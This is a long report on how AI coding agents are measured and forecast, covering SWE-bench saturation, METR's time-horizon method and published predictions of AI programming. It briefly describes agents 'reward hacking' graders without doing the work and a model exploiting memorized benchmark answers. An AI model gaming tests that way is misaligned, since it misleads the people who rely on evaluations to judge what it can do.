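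Benchmark scores barely showed the change. Companies mostly reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after software engineers checked them for fairness. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9 per cent on it, less than a point above the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents carry out jobs by typing commands. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 58.1 per cent there, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8 per cent.

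Small gains in reliability can have a large effect on long jobs, which may explain part of the mismatch. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will finish 36 per cent of such jobs. At 99.5 per cent, it will finish 78 per cent. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so this is only a rough estimate. The programmers' accounts are personal impressions, but Anthropic's figures are consistent with them. On the most open-ended tasks that its staff gave Claude, the success rate, as graded by another Claude model, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026.

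Agents also became better at handling long sessions. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and a day of commands and results may not fit. SWE-agent had cut all but the last five results to one line each. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work with "compaction", in which the agent shortens its history whenever the window is nearly full, keeping the most important parts. Claude Code was already summarising old material in a similar way. Summaries lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a replacement in which the agent keeps notes and can search everything that has dropped out of the window.

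### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified went from demanding to saturated in less than two years. In June, R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of fixing the bug. In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, for instance, the tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for things that the bug report doesn't describe. In one such task, the human programmer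 had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The bugs and their fixes are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench tasks. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's number, Google's model supplied the exact line of code that fixed the bug. Training on the answers probably mattered less at the start. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about as well on bugs from that year as on older ones.

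In its audit, OpenAI judged about 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable programmer, which makes the later scores look odd. Claude Mythos 5 failed only about 23 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Good guesses about what the tests expected could explain some of these passes, but memorized answers probably explain many. OpenAI found its own GPT-5.2 using memorized information. One task required an option with a specific name but didn't state the name, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had an option with that name.

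These faults make the last 10 or 20 points on the benchmark nearly meaningless, but the larger trend is still real. Agents can now do work on new projects that would take a person months, and memorized answers can't explain that.

### The newest models

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set of tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's checks found fewer leaked answers in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 set a record of 55.6 per cent on the benchmark (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Six months later Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3 per cent, so SWE-bench Pro too was running out of room to measure further progress.

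Benchmark makers have responded with harder editions. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 the same model scored 44.5 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI's September comparison with 57.9 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, gives results for two other benchmarks on which models still have room to improve:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
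|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% |

The table leaves out OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that Sol nearly matched Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at a quarter of the price per token.

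Rankings depend a good deal on the test. In OpenAI's September comparison, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came within half a point of GPT-6 Astra on the DeepSWE benchmark but scored only a third as high as Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Instructions can also affect results. For an earlier edition of FrontierCode, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to reuse suitable existing functions, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". The agent that repaired the requests library in 2024 fell short on this kind of code quality but still received full marks on SWE-bench.

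Any fixed set of tasks has a maximum score, which is one reason the research group METR instead measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

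## Measuring software skill by the length of tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, chose to measure agents by task length because they often have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed. Most people can picture a two-hour job, but a benchmark score of 60 per cent means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions.

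A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, and does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can do, largely because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

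METR wanted to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and the coding agents of 2025. No benchmark had questions both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the agents, so METR combined three sets, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains. The easiest set has 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each taking a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has machine-learning research problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours. HCAST supplies most of the tasks in between, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

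Every task has to be self-contained and clearly specified, with a result that a program can grade. It also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical multi-hour task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes.

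This method ignores people who tried and failed, so a task that defeated most of the testers can look easier than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A bigger problem is that people have rarely done the longest tasks. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates.

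### From success rates to a time horizon

Each agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent fools the grading program without doing the work. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. In its simplest form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, and *h* is the agent's 50 per cent horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Suppose an agent has a horizon of five hours:

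- For a 20-hour task, t/h is 4, so the probability of success is 1/5, or 20 per cent.
- To find the 80 per cent horizon, set *p* to 0.8. Then 1 + t/h must equal 1.25, so *t* is a quarter of five hours, or 75 minutes.
- For a 99 per cent horizon, t/h must equal 1/99, which makes *t* about three minutes.

The formula also implies that the odds of success, p/(1−p), equal h/t, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds. Statisticians call this a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, because the logarithm of the odds falls linearly as the logarithm of the length rises.

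Real agents' success rates can fall more steeply or more gently than this, so the full formula has another adjustable number, *b*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the horizon and applied it to models going back to 2019. In the first version, 80 per cent horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, whereas the simple formula makes them four times shorter. A factor of five corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86 and gives the agent in the example an 80 per cent horizon of one hour.

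Many uses of software require a success rate well above 80 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow in a similar way.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chances vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length is therefore only a rough guide to whether a particular agent can do it.

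The curve can fit the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, solved about 60 per cent of the tasks of one to two hours and none of those of two to four hours. The fitted curve was a compromise between these results and gave a horizon of 59 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the rise in those years probably exaggerates how much the models improved.

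### From three minutes to twelve hours

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than tripling every year. Growth might have sped up in 2024, but METR had few models to judge from. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date.

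In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The last row of this table comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the other rows are from METR's January figures.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
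| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the rows may not be exactly comparable. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. Switching from the old collection to the new one raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent, from 2 hours and 18 minutes, and lowered the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 by 35 per cent. Because old models scored lower and new ones higher, the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

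The growth rate is still better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. One untested possibility is that METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the published figure.

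Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The collection had few very long tasks, many of their lengths were guesses, and the model could already do nearly all of them. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the model's 80 per cent horizon had risen much less and stayed close to the earlier trend, so some of the jump at 50 per cent may have been noise. The 80 per cent figures are also uncertain, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that they should perhaps be about 20 per cent higher.

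METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger collection "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had reached the same limit as the makers of ordinary benchmarks. An agent that passes almost every task might have a horizon of 20 hours or 100, and the collection contained too few long tasks to tell which.

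### The update of November 2026

METR published its next round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year.

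These figures agree fairly well with the earlier series. A 40-hour week is about three doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, and GPT-6 Astra came out about ten months after Opus 4.5. But most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so the "working week" depends heavily on experts' guesses about how long people would need.

METR also tried to measure work that needs judgement. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks is harder to apply to such work because success can be hard to define or slow to confirm, as when researchers choose which direction to pursue. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's new tests.

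In the first, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. This is a direct test of research judgement, since METR's staff design evaluations as their job. Models had still improved over the past year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. The bar is presumably lower than the standard for a design that METR would actually use.

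In the second test, models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse at it than people.

Both tests show that an agent able to complete a week of programming can still be poor at deciding what is worth doing. They are much weaker evidence of how long that will last. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, and a doubling time cannot be calculated from ratings such as "borderline". Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

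### Rebuilding programs without their source code

Agents can do some much longer jobs than their time horizons suggest. In MirrorCode, a benchmark built by METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. It can run the original and see a set of test cases, but it can't read the source code or use the web. Since it has no code to translate piece by piece, it has to work out a structure for the whole program itself. *Import AI 453* (Clark, 2026) described the first results in April.

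Claude Opus 4.6 successfully reimplemented gotree, a program for handling evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. METR and Epoch AI guessed that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to reimplement it.

With Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, the simple formula gives a 13 per cent chance of success on a job of two 40-hour weeks, and less than 2 per cent on a job of 17 weeks. The full results, which Clark reported in *Import AI 466*, include too many successes for luck to be the general explanation. Models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once, and scored above 99 per cent on four more. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 each time. Claude Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. The best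 models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

The hardest program was ruff, which checks and tidies Python code. The agents also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that verifies email senders.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes two possible reasons from METR for why agents do so much better on MirrorCode. AI companies may already be training models on similar work, and the tasks come with a precise specification that the agent can check. Whenever the agent is unsure what the program should do, it can run the original and compare. Some of the simpler programs may also have been in the models' training data.

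Two jobs that would take a person equally long can therefore differ enormously in difficulty for an agent. How easily the work can be checked seems to explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. *Exploring the capabilities spike* used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on various properties and compared the grades with the agents' results. It found no simple, measurable property that accounted well for which tasks were easy for agents.

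### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's testers have the skills but not the background knowledge of someone who has worked on the project for years. METR therefore compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in eight hours. An experienced member of the team would often finish the same work much sooner, perhaps in an hour or two, so an agent that can do it saves that person less time than the horizon suggests.

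Real jobs are also messier, because they involve other people, unclear goals and results that a program can't grade. Kwa, West and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks even within their own collection. METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked at this problem in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. METR found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by recent agents. On that estimate, an agent that scores 80 per cent would produce acceptable changes for only about 40 per cent of the bugs. METR did not conclude that agents are incapable of better work, since an agent in a benchmark gets no comments from a reviewer, whereas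 a programmer can normally revise a rejected change. Better instructions might also help agents.

METR agrees with several criticisms, including that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. But it holds that the trend is not limited to its own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in fields other than software started from different levels but showed similar exponential growth.

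Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that the growth carries over to work inside AI companies. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their employees gave to AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

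Some of that gap is expected, because employees know their projects and work faster than METR's testers would. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Naam derived the longer estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, so they are not METR's own measurements. The direction of the gap is believable, since METR's studies point the same way, but its size is uncertain.

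If time horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, even a 33-fold gap would be only about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would lag METR's chart by a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the one on the chart between June and October 2026, roughly tripling the gap. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether that will continue.

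## What forecasters expected of AI programming, and when

Whether AI learned to program earlier than expected, as people often say, depends on which forecasters are meant and what they counted as programming. Forecasters have predicted dates decades apart for milestones as different as writing a short Python function, building a working payment website and doing the whole job of an AI researcher.

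### Three surveys of machine-learning researchers

The longest record of these forecasts comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. She and her colleagues asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies.

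One of the 32 milestones required an AI system to write "concise, efficient, human-readable" Python code for simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The system would get only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work, so this was an older kind of program synthesis. A milestone counted as feasible once a top laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent saw only a few milestones, and 36 people answered this one. Their combined forecast gave the milestone an even chance of being feasible by 2024, 8.2 years after the survey.

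The respondents expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds in three years and to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in 5.6 years. They expected it to take longer to code quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm.

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over four whole occupations. Respondents expected AI research to be the last of the four by a wide margin. Those who had studied in Europe gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do the job within 80 years, and those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 124 years. For surgeons, the two groups' estimates were 46 and 41 years.

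These dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 or 50 years. The two methods should give similar answers, and for the Python milestone they did. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows that the median respondent in one group expected a 50 per cent chance in 10 years, and the median respondent in the other gave a 50 per cent chance within 10 years. (The figure of 8.2 years comes from averaging everyone's probability curves, so people who expected the milestone very soon can make the date earlier.) For the job of AI researcher, the answers were very different. One group expected a 50 per cent chance in 50 years, while the other gave only a 10 per cent chance within 50 years.

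Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the forecasts even more. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Other respondents, who had first thought about particular occupations, predicted that automating all occupations would take 122 years. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first.

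AI Impacts points out that a "math researcher" should be harder to automate than "math research", because a job includes everything its holder has to do. The 2016 answers therefore don't measure how far simple programming is from AI research, but they do show that AI researchers expected AI to take over their own work very late.

### Predicting the past

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander later graded the forecasts and judged that AI reached the Python milestone in 2021, the year of Codex, about three years ahead of the combined forecast. A language model that writes the program on request is at least as useful as the system in the question. A strict grader might still object that quicksort appears many times in the model's training data, which includes most of GitHub, so the model doesn't need to work it out from examples.

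AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses between June and August 2022, when Codex was already a year old. According to Alexander, the respondents expected the Python milestone in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, puts their answer at about 2027. The gap may come from different ways of combining the answers. Both dates are four to six years after AI had reached the milestone.

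Perhaps the 2022 respondents assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done, and so took the question to mean something harder. Alexander checked this explanation using ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed and, in his graders' judgement, reached five more milestones. Those had not been reached when the survey was taken, so the explanation does not cover them, yet the respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that many experts choose a number based on how hard a task sounds, such as five to ten years for medium difficulty, and give much the same number whenever they are asked. That would make the 2016 panel look much more accurate than the 2022 panel even if both used the same method.

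The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order. Respondents again expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so when he wrote.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the third survey, from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. By then the expected date for simple Python code was 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. The new survey also included larger jobs, each of which an AI system had to finish without further human help:

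- Building a website that handles payments, including the secure payment system, had at least an even chance by 2028.
- Downloading an open language model and training it further, so that it scored better on a chosen benchmark, also had at least an even chance by 2028.
- Replicating a study from a leading machine-learning conference would take about 12 years, until 2035.
- Carrying out a new study and writing a paper good enough for such a conference would take 19 years, until 2042.

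AI has almost certainly reached the first two, up to two years ahead of the forecast. Both are smaller jobs than rebuilding a 61,000-line program from its behaviour, which agents did in 2026, and a machine can check the results of both. The last two involve choosing experiments and interpreting results as well as programming, and the respondents evidently thought this would make a great difference.

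In 2016, the median AI researcher surveyed gave a zero per cent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job within ten years, and by 2023 that figure had risen only to 5 per cent. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most popular category was computing and mathematics. The respondents may have known better than anyone how hard their work was, but they may also have found it hard to imagine being replaced.

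### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

By 2026 forecasters could extrapolate from METR's time horizons. On 14 January Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50 per cent horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. She saw a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40.

Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5, the best measured model at the time, which had a time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the best horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Recent growth seemed faster, though this was uncertain, so she raised her estimate to 24 hours.

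On 5 March Cotra withdrew her forecast. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, already half the level she had predicted, with more than nine months to go. She doubted the exact figure, but the results on individual tasks were harder to dismiss. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that were expected to take a person more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that agents' time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could still be measured.

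Cotra also wondered whether time horizons would still be meaningful at that length. One person has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a project that takes months. If most long projects consist of shorter ones, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. She thought this probably would not work completely, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

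The latest measurement puts GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is well above her January median, at the upper end of her range, and far below her March guess. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and at METR's latest doubling time the trend would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December. METR has also changed its task collection since January, so this isn't quite the test she was forecasting. On present evidence, though, her January forecast was too low and her March correction was somewhat too high.

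In January she had also given a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, with no people needed to come up with ideas or carry them out. Some other forecasters told her this was a bit high. In March, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she stood by the estimate and added that full automation would take surprising progress in research judgement and creativity. With under four weeks of the year left, people still choose the research problems at the leading laboratories.

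Forecasts for easily checked work were much higher. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of "years to decades" at 50 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but only for software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 per cent reliability, the predicted horizon for these tasks was more like hours or days. A forecaster could therefore expect both a week-long and a decade-long horizon in the same month, depending on the type of task and the reliability required.

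### Dates for a superhuman coder

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate first their programming and then their research. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" appears in March 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) defines this as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

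A scenario's date may differ from its authors' best guess. Lifland's own median was 2030, later than the December 2028 given by the model he had helped to build, because he had added time for mistakes the model might contain. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third author all moved their dates later during 2025.

The authors then switched to a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Within about a year, the authors had moved their dates later and then earlier again,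 and Lifland ended up close to where he started.

The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (summer 2026), moved the dates slightly earlier and changed the method. The authors had been extrapolating METR's time horizons, but they could not agree on what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now put the most weight on uplift (*u*), which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assumed that the benefit, *u* − 1, grows exponentially.

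Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The benefit, which is uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That is about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and put the Automated Coder's arrival in spring 2028. If the benefit doubles every three and a half months instead, the arrival date is late 2027. If the doubling time is five months but present uplift is only 1.2, the benefit has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date is spring 2029.

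The authors also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, and Kokotajlo was struck that all their methods gave him about the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs himself and the authors concede that they may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their existing views. A third participant in the update gave a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, leaving a 20 per cent chance that it comes later or not at all. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

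The authors also compared their scenario with events and found that AI had progressed 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, depending on the measure. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, somewhat later than the scenario forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the section on early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", as very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because it predicted that China would concentrate its AI projects and computing power under the state, and the authors saw no sign of this.

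### Ninety per cent of the code

Some forecasts about programming have been much too early. In the 1960s, Simon predicted that the occupation would probably die out. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

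His first deadline therefore fell between June and September 2025, and his second in March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant. His forecast looks most accurate if he meant Anthropic's own, since a company that makes a coding agent is likely to use it heavily. Claude's share of that code was above 80 per cent in May 2026, eight months after the first deadline and two months after the second, still short of "essentially all". If he meant all code everywhere, he was probably wrong by much more.

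The forecast was still better than its reputation. AI's share of the code written at Anthropic had been only a few percent shortly before he spoke, and he was right that people would still make the larger decisions. But the share of code was a poor thing to predict, because it overstates how much of the work AI has taken over.

In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what had changed in three years. Amodei replied that AI had improved about as fast as he expected, but he was not sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code", which was ahead of other areas and where models had moved beyond the level of professionals.

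### How the forecasts compare

Forecasters have done reasonably well at predicting benchmark scores over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasters were about right on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. They were far off only on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where they expected 62 per cent and the best model scored 82.

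Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Revenue measures AI's abilities only indirectly, and Todd's scoring covers much more than programming, but his ranking of the groups fits the programming forecasts well.

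| Forecaster | Date made | Event and forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | Simple Python programs: 2024 | Reached in 2021 |
| The same survey | 2016 | Job of AI researcher: 2066 or much later | Not reached |
| Machine-learning researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 | Simple Python programs: 2025 to 2027 | Already reached |
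| Machine-learning researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Payment website; further training of a language model: 2028 | Almost certainly reached |
| The same survey | 2023 | A publishable machine-learning study: 2042 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | March 2025 | 90% of code: by September 2025; nearly all: by March 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | Superhuman coder: March 2027 | Not yet due; progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace |
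| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder: 2030 | Not yet due |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Longest time horizon at year's end: 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Cotra | March 2026 | The same: over 100 hours | About 40 hours |

The table supports the claim that AI became good at programming earlier than most machine-learning researchers expected. But the people closest to the leading companies mostly expected programming to advance at least as fast as it did. The table also isn't a fair sample, because people remember striking forecasts better than dull ones.

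The order in which AI gained skills is better evidence that programming came early than the dates alone. In 2016, researchers expected machines to write quicksort well after they could fold laundry, but the opposite happened. If researchers had only underestimated AI progress in general, their dates would all have been too late, but the order would have been right.

AI has done well-defined programming tasks earlier than surveyed researchers expected. The forecasts that matter most for automating AI research, for a superhuman coder and for the job of AI researcher, are still untested because their dates lie ahead. The surveyed researchers expected a very long gap between AI writing simple programs and AI doing their own job, partly because they thought their work required much more than writing code.

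## Does programming need general intelligence?

The researchers who expected machines to program late had an old argument on their side. It holds that a machine able to program well would need general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and reason about almost any subject, as people can. No single author set out the whole argument, but people who built software, or tried to automate the work, supplied its parts:

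1. Requests for programs are incomplete, and a programmer needs knowledge of the world to fill the gaps.
2. The hard part of making software is deciding what it should do.
3. All the parts of a large program have to fit together.
4. A machine that programs well must therefore be generally intelligent.

### Knowledge, decisions and size

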